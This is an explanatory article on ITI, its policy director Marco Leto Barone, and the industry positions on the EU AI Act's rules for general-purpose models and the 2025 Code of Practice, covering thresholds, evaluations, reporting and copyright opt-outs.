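# Marco Leto Barone and ITI on the EU AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

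## Marco Leto Barone's role at ITI and the rules he works on

Marco Leto Barone is a Brussels-based policy director at the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington-based trade association of technology companies. He leads ITI's European policy and advocacy work on artificial intelligence, other new technologies and data, according to his *Speaker profile* at the European Internet Forum. He joined ITI as a policy fellow in March 2019, according to *Marco Leto Barone*, his entry in The Org's online staff directory. Before that he was a technology policy trainee at DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, and an intern in the Brussels office of the consultancy Brunswick Group. He was a senior manager at ITI in August 2024 and a policy director by July 2025. Guido Lobrano, a lawyer who came from the European industry confederation BusinessEurope in 2017, heads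 ITI's European work, according to his own *Speaker profile* at the European Internet Forum.

The main law in Leto Barone's field is the EU AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years after he joined ITI, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of the argument since 2023 has concerned general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The Act sets specific duties for providers of these models, and since July 2025 providers have been able to follow a voluntary Code of Practice (the Code) to show that they meet those duties. ITI lobbied on both texts, and its members include several of the companies they apply to.

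### ITI and its members

ITI began in Chicago in 1916 as an association of office-appliance manufacturers and now represents 80 companies. Mike Flynn told a US Senate committee on ITI's behalf that these companies include chipmakers, cloud companies, application developers and "leading frontier AI labs", meaning the companies that train the most capable models (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*).

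Google and OpenAI are members of ITI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and so is Amazon, according to TelecomLive's *AI safeguards*. Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic were members in August 2024, according to Andrews' *How different stakeholders are thinking about EU AI Act compliance*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. All six companies make general-purpose models, but most ITI members do other work. In 2022 the members also included SAP, Siemens, Ericsson, Mastercard and Toyota, which are more likely to buy models or build on them than to sell them.

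These companies want different things from a law on models. A company that trains a model has reason to want light documentation duties. A downstream provider, which builds an AI system on a model often made by another company, needs some of that documentation to comply with the law itself. Flynn argued that a rule on models also affects chip and cloud companies, because it changes how cloud companies allocate computing power and plan data centres, which in turn affects the market for chips. An ITI position has to be acceptable to all these kinds of companies.

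Individual members may not share ITI's position, as Anthropic's departure in September 2026 showed. ITI had written to the armed services committees of the US Congress, asking them to strip three export-control bills on chips and chipmaking equipment from the annual defence bill. Anthropic supported all three bills and gave up its membership. ITI's spokesperson told Axios that the letter reflected "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership". The dispute did not concern European law, but the same caution applies to ITI's statements on the AI Act. Axios notes that Anthropic had also split from OpenAI and Google over AI safety legislation, so ITI's signature under such a statement is weak evidence of what Anthropic, or any other single member, thought of it.

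### What he has said and what ITI has signed

The same distinction holds between ITI and the people who work for it. Leto Barone has commented on the Act in the press under his own name. Shortly after the Act entered into force, he told Andrews that ITI's members were most concerned with how it would interact with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. ITI was also pressing regulators to examine how the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, would apply to AI. He also wanted national authorities to interpret the AI Act the same way: "If something is allowed in Spain, it should be allowed in Sweden." *Implementing AI governance in a global compliance environment*, a recorded discussion from September 2024 (Lang Wandel, Casovan and Leto Barone, 2024), covers how companies in the EU, the United States and elsewhere were putting AI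 rules into practice.

He commented again when the Commission published the Code in July 2025. In a statement quoted by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he said companies would have to decide whether the Code was workable. He called for clear Commission guidelines on the scope of its measures and for enough time to comply.

In these press comments he was stating ITI's position in his own words, and neither article reports a private opinion that differs from it. Andrews attributes ITI's paper on its EU AI policy priorities to the association alone. In it, ITI asked the Commission and the member states to coordinate their requirements and cut regulatory overlap. It also asked them to base their guidance on international standards and to quickly set up bodies such as the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose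 models.

ITI signed many of its statements on the Act jointly with other associations, though. *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) and *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) both date from the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on the final text of a law. *Putting Simplification into Action* came out in May 2025, while the Code was nearing completion. *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concerned the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties.

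| Date | Statement | ITI's co-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2023 | *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* | AFNUM, AmCham EU, Anitec-Assinform, ASIC, BSA, BVDW, CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, eco, European Tech Alliance, Infobalt, SAPIE, ZIPSEE Digital Poland, ZPP |
| 27 November 2023 | *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* | BSA, CCIA, Developers Alliance, DOT Europe, eco |
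| May 2025 | *Putting Simplification into Action* | Allied for Startups, Anitec-Assinform, BSA, CCIA Europe, Confederation of Danish Industry, Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, DOT Europe, EuroISPA, ZPP |
| 10 April 2026 | *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* | ACEA, ACT, AmCham EU, ASIC, BSA, BVDW, CCIA Europe, Chamber of Progress, Developers Alliance, DOT Europe, eco, EuroISPA, FEDMA, ZPP |

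Only three associations joined ITI on all four statements: the Business Software Alliance (BSA), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and DOT Europe, which all represent technology companies. The other signatories varied with the subject. Six associations, all from information technology, signed the November 2023 statement, which dealt almost entirely with models and training data. The April 2026 statement also covered high-risk systems and the labelling of AI-generated content, and its signatories included the European carmakers' association (ACEA) and a federation of data and marketing companies (FEDMA).

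None of the four statements names an individual or indicates which association drafted which passage. Every signatory endorsed the wording, so a given sentence may be a compromise that ITI would have put differently on its own. Associations that sign the same statement may also still disagree. ITI and CCIA both signed the statement of May 2025, in which they called the latest draft of the Code too complex and partly outside the scope of the Act, but two months later they reacted to the final text in different tones. Andrews reported that Boniface de Champris of CCIA told the press it was still overly prescriptive and still went beyond the Act. Leto Barone left it to companies to judge the text and asked for guidelines.

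### The AI Act's rules for uses and for models

The Act began as a law about how AI is used. Digital Watch's *Unpacking the EU AI Act* describes its four categories of AI system. The Act bans some practices, such as manipulating people's behaviour without their knowledge. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data governance, human oversight, robustness and accuracy, and must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. A third category carries only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Everything else faces few rules or none. The Commission estimates that most AI in the EU falls into the last two categories.

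One company can have products in several of the Act's categories. Roche, the biotechnology company, told Andrews that it sells medical-device software that counts as high-risk, uses AI in research that the Act exempts, and offers minimal-risk lifestyle applications. Roche has to sort them correctly and, in the words of its policy head Johan Ordish, "not paint all AI systems with the same brush."

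A general-purpose model does not fit easily into such a scheme, because it has no single use. The same model can draft a birthday message or rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Several companies may also be involved in a single product. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. ("Foundation model" was the usual term in the 2023 negotiations for roughly what the final Act calls a general-purpose AI model.) In the hiring example, one company trains the model, another may train it further on recruitment data, a software company builds it into a screening tool, and an employer uses the tool. A law based only on the final use would place its main duties on the software company and the employer, although the company that trained the original model knows most about how it works.

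The legislators therefore added a second set of rules for the models themselves, over the objections of ITI and other associations that wanted the law to regulate only how AI is used. Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give downstream providers the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

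Article 55 adds to the Article 53 duties for one class of GPAI models, those with systemic risk, which the Act defines by their high-impact capabilities. Their providers must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce any EU-wide risks it could create, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties apply regardless of how customers use the model. This is their clearest difference from the four categories, which depend on how a system is used.

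The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. It gained the power to do so in August 2026 for new models and will gain it in August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Most of the Act's other provisions were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Digital Omnibus has since deferred some obligations for high-risk systems, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported when Parliament gave its final approval.

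### The Code of Practice

The Code sets out how thorough an evaluation has to be and what a copyright policy should contain, details that Articles 53 and 55 leave out. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls the Code key to putting the Act into effect. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

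The experts released three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. They took written comments on the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* until 28 November and on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until 30 March. The Commission had planned to publish the final text in May but published it on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before the duties began to apply.

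The final Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. Under the transparency chapter, signatories fill in a standard documentation form for each model. They hand over the information meant for the AI Office or a national authority only when that body requests it and states the legal basis. The copyright chapter covers signatories' copyright policies and the conduct of their web crawlers. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories commit to a written framework for systemic risk, in which they set out the level of risk they would accept, estimate when their models might exceed their highest risk tiers, and describe their security measures.

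No company has to sign the Code. It creates no binding obligations, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains, and its stated purpose is to help providers meet duties they already have under the Act. Providers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act, as Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025) notes. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that this Code is adequate for that purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission also promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

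Under EU law, authorities presume that a company following a harmonised European standard, a technical norm written at the Commission's request, meets the requirements the standard covers. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out that the Code confers no such "presumption of conformity", so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. A provider that declines to sign has the same duties and must show by some other adequate means that it meets them. Even a company that doesn't intend to sign has reason to care about the wording, since the Code is the most detailed account available of what the AI Office considers sufficient. Mishcon de Reya also sees signs in the Code's structure that it could become the model for binding rules.

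## Whether the law should regulate AI models, and how strictly

In the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* of 27 November 2023, ITI and five other associations argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI according to their risk and not single out a type of technology. The statement came nine days before a trilogue at which negotiators hoped to settle the rules on foundation models. By 2025 those rules were law, and ITI was objecting instead to how much the Code would require of model providers.

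### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The signatories appealed to the Act's original design, under which a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of what it can do to the applicants, whether it runs on a large general-purpose model or a small one built for the purpose. If the law adds duties because of the model inside, two tools that pose the same risk face different rules. The signatories also objected to labels such as "highly capable" and "high impact", because the criteria behind them had no clear link to the risk of a finished product, which can be harmless even when the model in it is very capable.

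They were open to some rules on models. They wrote that any technical measure of capability should rest on scientific consensus and on consultation with industry, academics and civil society. Any duties should leave room for co-regulation, in which companies and outside experts help shape the rules. They proposed that the Act include a formal mechanism for foundation model providers to share information about capabilities and limitations with the companies that deploy their models, so that those companies could comply with the rules for their own uses.

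Parliament wanted to regulate the models themselves, and its proposed Article 28b set requirements that a foundation model had to meet before anyone built it into a product. The member states, in the Council's Article 4b, preferred to regulate general-purpose AI systems that might have high-risk uses, and to let the Commission adjust the requirements later. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a Spanish presidency note dated 28 November, sets out both approaches and a compromise between them.

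France, Germany and Italy had meanwhile broken with the presidency. On 18 November they circulated a paper that started from the same premise as ITI's statement, that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Developers would publish technical sheets giving their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, and would face sanctions only after repeated breaches. ITI and its co-signatories did not ask for this limit on sanctions. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had already said he did not want to leave foundation models to later decisions.

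The presidency's compromise was much closer to Parliament's position. It placed some duties on every general-purpose model and further duties on models with systemic risk, and it allowed providers to show compliance through codes of practice. It also required providers to give downstream companies enough information to understand a model's "capabilities and limitations", which is almost the wording of the joint statement. The presidency's note appeared only a day after the statement, so the statement is unlikely to have been the cause. Article 53 of the final Act kept the information-sharing duty, but alongside the other duties on models rather than in place of them. The Act was less demanding than the compromise in one respect, because it required evaluation only for models with systemic risk rather than for every general-purpose model.

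### The compute threshold

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Benchmarks can establish this, but the Act also presumes it if the model's training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic additions and multiplications). The presidency's compromise had set this threshold at 10²⁶ and included a separate criterion for models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Under the final Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on grounds that include its reach. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model is an exception.

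A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. For two models trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimates are:

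| Parameters | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 400 billion | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

A model trained on that much data crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

The formula ignores how a model is used, which is ITI's complaint. The extra duties of Article 55 apply to the larger model even if customers only use it to draft birthday messages, but not to the smaller one even if customers use it to rank job applicants, though the ranking tool itself would still be high-risk. Models with 110 and 112 billion parameters would fall on opposite sides of the threshold despite being nearly identical. The larger model in the table would have been below the presidency's limit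 of 10²⁶. A tenfold change so late in the negotiations is hard to reconcile with the scientific consensus that the signatories had asked for.

However, a provider can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody knows how customers will use the model. The presumption also selects models for their providers to investigate, without declaring them dangerous. And some of the gravest risks correspond to no product category. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named four that every provider in this class would have to assess: large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Nobody markets a tool for making biological weapons, so a law that sorts products by intended use would have trouble reaching someone who tries to make such a weapon with an ordinary chatbot.

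Another reply to ITI is that a flaw in a model reaches every product built on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-society group, gave this argument a legal basis in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (CDT, 2025). Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. If a risk comes from the underlying model, redesigning the system is unlikely to remove it. Many products built on such a model also fall outside the high-risk rules.

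This exposes a weakness in ITI's alternative. A software company that learns of a bias in the model behind its hiring tool can warn customers or change supplier, but it usually can't retrain the model. The reply is a good reason to place some duties on model providers, but a poor defence of the threshold, because a flaw in the 70-billion-parameter model spreads to the products built on it too.

### Outside assessment of models

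In May 2025, ITI and nine other associations criticized the third draft of the Code in *Putting Simplification into Action*. Besides raising copyright, they objected to mandatory third-party involvement in risk assessments, complex notification and reporting requirements, and the draft's ambiguous impact on downstream providers. They cited no measures and gave each complaint only a few words.

Under Measure II.11.1 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from 2 November 2025, independent assessors would have to examine a model before its release for every systemic risk that the provider had identified. Models were exempt if they were derived from one that had already passed or were at least as safe as another on the market. A provider that searched properly and found no qualified assessor could still release the model, but had to count the missing assessment as added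 uncertainty when it judged the risk. The drafters had already made two concessions to companies: they delayed the start because of complaints that there were too few capable assessors, and they let providers turn away assessors who would not protect trade secrets.

Appendix 3.5 of the final Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rule. Providers must use outside evaluators unless the model is comparably safe to an earlier one or they can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, notes that the safety comparison depends on details such as a model's architecture, which a provider typically has only for its own models. A company releasing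 its most capable model yet would struggle to use the safety exemption.

The outsiders' task did change. In the draft, they carried out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". In the final chapter, they only evaluate the model, and the provider draws the conclusions about overall risk. If no outsider took part, Measure 7.4 requires the provider to explain to the AI Office which exemption applied.

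The rules for testing after release became partly stricter and partly looser. Under Measure 3.5, providers give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model, to a version with the fewest safety restrictions, and to any available record of the model's step-by-step reasoning. The draft's equivalent measure did not mention that record. But the final text exempts comparably safe models, and it lets a provider delay publication of an evaluator's findings for 30 business days rather than the draft's 30 days.

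The text therefore changed only slightly in the associations' favour on this point. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement on the day of publication, Boniface de Champris still gave external evaluations as his example of a disproportionate measure. It is harder to say whether they go beyond the Act. Article 55 does not require an external evaluator, and recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". This supports the associations if the Code is read as a list of obligations, but it matters less if the Code is one optional way to comply.

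CDT welcomed outside assessment as a further layer of scrutiny but thought the draft too weak, because it did not require assessors to look for risks beyond those the provider had selected.

### Notification and reporting

The drafters had also heard complaints about paperwork before May 2025. They wrote in the third draft that many stakeholders, especially providers, feared reports that would add little to safety, and they removed some of those reports. The final chapter removed more but brought one back.

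| Duty | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the AI Office on each model | By release (II.14.4) | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report, if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith (7.7) |
| Updates to that report | After a material change (II.8.7) | After a material change, and at least every six months for the provider's most capable models (7.6) |
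| Separate assessment of plans and risks for a model in development | Within four weeks of notifying the AI Office of the model (II.9.2) | No equivalent separate assessment |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm (II.12.3) | Same four deadlines (9.3) |
| Keeping incident records | At least 36 months (II.12.4) | At least five years (9.4) |
| Keeping model documentation | At least 12 months after the model's retirement (II.15.1) | At least 10 years after release (10.1) |

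The six-monthly update is the clearest change against ITI's position. The third draft did not require companies to re-evaluate models every six months, and it tied new reports to material changes. The final rule has exceptions, for instance if the model has not changed or if the provider will release a more capable one within a month. Smaller companies may also give less detail.

The incident deadlines hardly changed between the draft and the final Code. A provider has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model, ten days for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The ten-day deadline is a little narrower than in the draft, where it covered grave physical harm. The drafters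 had adapted the timetable from Article 73, which governs incidents with high-risk systems. Article 55 itself imposes the duty to report, so the associations could hardly object to more than the detail of the reports.

The Code became shorter, but not all of its requirements became less demanding. The safety commitments fell from 16 to 10, partly because the drafters merged some of them. A provider has fewer separate documents to send, but must update the main one more often and keep its records for longer.

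### Effects on downstream providers

The associations did not explain what they found ambiguous about the Code's effect on downstream providers. One likely source of ambiguity is the position of a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by training it further on recruitment data. If the change makes that company a model provider, the company could take on duties designed for the original developer. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that such a company's duties should extend only to its own modifications. The drafters left the AI Office to specify which modifications count, so the ambiguity was real, but they could not remove it on their own.

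Measure II.4.7 of the draft Code of Practice required a model provider that knew too little about the products built on its model to make its best efforts to get the information from licensees and downstream providers. A similar duty applied to monitoring after release. The drafters had already dropped a stricter rule, which would have made providers collect this information through their licences.

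Samwald and colleagues softened this further in the final chapter. Measure 3.5 lists ways to monitor a released model, such as user feedback and rewards for people who report faults, but includes no specific duty to seek information from downstream companies. Cooperation with those companies now appears in a recital, where it "may involve" agreements to share information. These changes clearly moved the text in the direction ITI wanted. Who counts as a modifier remained a matter for Commission guidelines.

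### The criticism that the Code asked too little

Civil-society groups and some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act criticized the third draft as too lenient. The draft listed risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, in an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". A provider had to assess them only if they were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The lawmakers objected that this made the assessment voluntary, which they had never intended.

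The dispute is about how to read the Act's definition of systemic risk. Article 3(65) describes a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and then mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, among other harms. The Code's drafters emphasized the opening words. Discrimination can come from a weak model as easily as from a strong one, and they thought other parts of the Act and laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation dealt with it better.

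CDT answered that the most advanced models amplify existing risks through their reach. It also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers, which suggests that some discrimination grows with capability. CDT found gaps in the other laws too. For example, the Digital Services Act's risk-assessment duties apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

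The drafters' reading partly addresses ITI's 2023 complaint because it ties the "high impact" label to particular dangers that come with advanced capabilities. But as CDT's objection shows, this reading can leave out harms that come from a model's wide use.

The final chapter is a compromise. Under Measure 2.1, a provider must list and analyse possible systemic risks from the types in Appendix 1.1, which include risks to fundamental rights, and then decide which are systemic for its model. Providers must now consider these risks, but whether they must fully assess them still depends on their own judgement, except for a short list of specified risks that always need a full assessment. Benifei told Andrews that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He and other members of Parliament also complained that late changes had weakened risk assessment and public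 transparency. The published texts support part of the complaint about transparency. Under the draft, providers would have published the risk frameworks themselves where necessary, with redactions, while the final chapter calls only for summaries.

### Industry reactions to the final Code

Andrews reported that Leto Barone, in a guarded statement, said ITI would wait to see how the Commission and the member states assessed the Code's fit with the Act. Leto Barone's quoted remarks do not mention outside evaluators or reporting, so they don't show whether he or ITI thought its May objections had been met.

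Two of its co-signatories were more explicit, and they disagreed. BSA (2025) welcomed the Code as more flexible and workable, better aligned with the scope of the Act, and more protective of trade secrets. It said the drafters had partly addressed some of its concerns, but other provisions still worried it. CCIA Europe acknowledged that the safety measures were clearer, but it still saw overreach and said that companies that signed the Code remained worse off than those that did not.

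A day after the code's publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. The associations had warned in May that an unchanged draft would deter participation. Google and OpenAI later signed, as did Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and Microsoft, but Meta is not on the European Commission's list of signatories. The signatures are weak evidence that these companies liked the text, since the Act's duties would have applied to them even if they had declined. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers outside evaluators and incident deadlines, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

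## Copyright and disclosure of training data

In their *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* of November 2023, ITI and its co-signatories also opposed new duties on copyrighted training data. They argued that EU law already covered this, chiefly through the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive. That exception allows copying for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out.

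### How the text and data mining exception works

To train a model, developers usually copy works into a dataset, then reformat and process them (Verfassungsblog, 2025). This copying is generally illegal without a licence or an exception. American developers can plead fair use, a broad defence that courts apply case by case, but EU law relies on specific exceptions. One of these, Article 4 of the Directive, covers copying "lawfully accessible" works for text and data mining. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) quotes the Directive's definition of such mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

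Suppose a newspaper publisher wants search engines to list its articles but doesn't want AI companies to train on them. It can say so in robots.txt, a text file in which a website tells crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) where they may go. Publishers have had to write separate rules for each company's crawler, according to OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. A draft standard from October 2026 would replace these with one shared rule. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduces its example:

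```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line identifies the rule as one about AI training, the second prohibits training on the whole site, and the third makes an exception for the press kit.

A developer's crawler then reaches the site and reads the file. The Article 4 exception lets the developer copy the freely available articles for training without permission or payment, unless the publisher has reserved its rights. If it has, the developer needs a licence for the articles but may still copy the press kit. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that, on Szpunar's reading, a developer that gets round a paywall or copies from an obvious pirate site loses the exception whether or not the publisher has opted out.

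Crawlers can ignore the file, and it covers only the site it sits on. If another site republishes an article without a reservation, a crawler will find no opt-out there. A label inside the article or image file would be copied along with the work, but Boniface de Champris of CCIA objects in *Copyright & AI* (2026) that such labels can be altered and that websites routinely strip them out.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised on 30 October 2026 to follow the shared rule. Sasson noted that none of them had put it into practice by 1 November.

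### The 2023 case against new duties

The signatories mainly argued that the exception and its opt-out could already handle AI-related copyright problems. This is plausible for a developer that trains its models in the EU. But copyright is territorial, and if a developer copies a newspaper's articles on servers in the United States, the publisher may have no claim under EU law. Existing law could therefore bind European developers to an opt-out that their American rivals were free to ignore. Recital 106 of the final Act addresses this problem by stating that any provider that puts a model on the EU market should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. However, a recital only guides interpretation, so it leaves room for dispute.

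They also thought copyright did not belong in a law "primarily focused on health, safety, and fundamental rights". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly protects intellectual property, which weakens this objection. Still, a publisher's lost licence fee is a different kind of harm from those the Act's high-risk rules address, such as a biased decision about a job applicant.

Their procedural complaint was stronger. They wrote that no impact assessment or stakeholder consultation supported these "late additions". The Commission had assessed its original proposal in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and that proposal contained no copyright duties for model providers. But the other duties on general-purpose models were also missing from it, so the complaint is not a particular reason to drop the copyright ones. An assessment might also have found them useful.

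### What Article 53 requires

The legislators adopted two duties anyway. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a copyright policy, which must in particular cover how they identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Directive, as Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* explains. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content, using a template from the AI Office.

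The two duties change who can check compliance, but they give rightsholders no new right to refuse or to be paid. Under copyright law alone, the newspaper would have to find out that a developer had ignored its opt-out and then sue. Now the AI Office supervises every provider's compliance with Article 53, whether or not the provider has signed the Code, as the European Commission (2026) told Parliament in a written reply.

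### The Code's copyright measures

The complaints about the draft Code in *Putting Simplification into Action* included "some copyright measures outside the scope of the AI Act", which the signatories did not name. Four measures in the third draft are worth comparing with Article 53(1)(c):

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 | Basis in Article 53(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
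| Opt-outs | Follow robots.txt and other suitable protocols | Largely the same | Explicit |
| Datasets collected by others | Make reasonable efforts to learn whether the collector's crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No equivalent measure | Indirect |
| Outputs that infringe copyright | Make reasonable efforts to limit memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | Adopt appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards | Only the general duty to have a copyright policy |
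| Complaints | Give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain | Largely the same | Not mentioned |

The objection applies most clearly to the complaints procedure, since Article 53 contains no such requirement. It may also apply to the measure on outputs, because the Article singles out opt-outs, which concern a model's inputs, and does not specifically address its outputs. But a model that reproduces a newspaper article word for word can infringe copyright, so a policy for complying with copyright law could reasonably cover outputs. It is less clear whether the objection applies to the measure on other people's datasets, because a developer that downloads a ready-made dataset makes its own copies of the works in it and may need the exception for those copies.

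The associations got part of what they may have wanted. The drafters dropped the measure on datasets, but they kept the complaints procedure and made the wording on outputs firmer. xAI did not sign the copyright chapter and publicly called its provisions overreach.

Opt-outs have the clearest legal basis of the four, but they are also disputed. Robots.txt is the only protocol the Code names. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) extended the commitment to other protocols if they came from a cross-industry standards process, or if they were state-of-the-art, widely adopted by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in EU-level talks. The final version also requires the agreed protocols to be technically implementable, which helps developers.

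There is no agreed list of opt-out protocols yet. The Commission closed a consultation on the list on 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*, and plans to review the published list at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. A first workshop in June ended in disagreement, and the Commission delayed the second. De Champris complains that the Commission shut technology trade associations, which would include ITI, out of the workshops. He considers all seven protocols under discussion unfit, including one that French publishers developed. CCIA's members would bear the cost of following the protocols, so he is not neutral. But Creative Commons, which promotes the open licensing of creative works, also sees no agreed standard.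 Its *Key Issues* (2026), an outline for a Commission consultation, adds that developers do not respect the tools that exist and proposes an EU registry of opt-outs.

Until there is a list, a company can follow the Code and still infringe copyright. The third draft expressly left rightsholders free to reserve their rights in "any appropriate manner". According to Cornelißen, Szpunar thinks even a sentence in a website's terms of use could count as a reservation if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

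### The training summary and trade secrets

A publisher also needs to know whether anyone ignored its opt-out. It may be able to tell from its server logs that a crawler visited, but not whether the articles ended up in a training set or whether the developer got them from another site. On 30 July 2025 a coalition of organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected the final Code and the Commission's newly published template for the training summary. They said that the Code did not strike a fair balance and that the template would not provide enough transparency about the works used.

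Under the template, providers name the large public datasets they used and describe other sources, such as licensed material and user data, in more general terms. For content they scraped from the web themselves, they list the top 10% of domains by the amount taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that scraped a million domains would name 100,000 of them. The list would probably include a national newspaper but might omit a local news site. Even a listed publisher could not tell from the summary which articles the developer took, or whether it took them before or after the publisher opted out.

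The coalition's criticism therefore holds for individual works. The template is more useful to large rightsholders, who can use it to decide whom to sue or approach for a licence.

Opponents of detailed disclosure argue that it would give away trade secrets. A developer's choice of sources, and the proportions in which it mixes them, can affect how good a model is, and competitors could copy both. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could chill the development of models in Europe, but he did not identify the requirements. Neither of ITI's joint statements on these subjects mentions trade secrets. In May 2025 the signatories asked only for an "innovation-friendly approach" to the template, without explaining what it should contain.

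Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary of training data should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, so that copyright holders can enforce their rights while trade secrets stay protected. Protecting trade secrets is a strong reason not to publish the full details of the training data, but a much weaker reason not to tell one publisher, on request, whether a crawler took its articles, because the answer would reveal little about the rest of the dataset.

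### Like Company v Google

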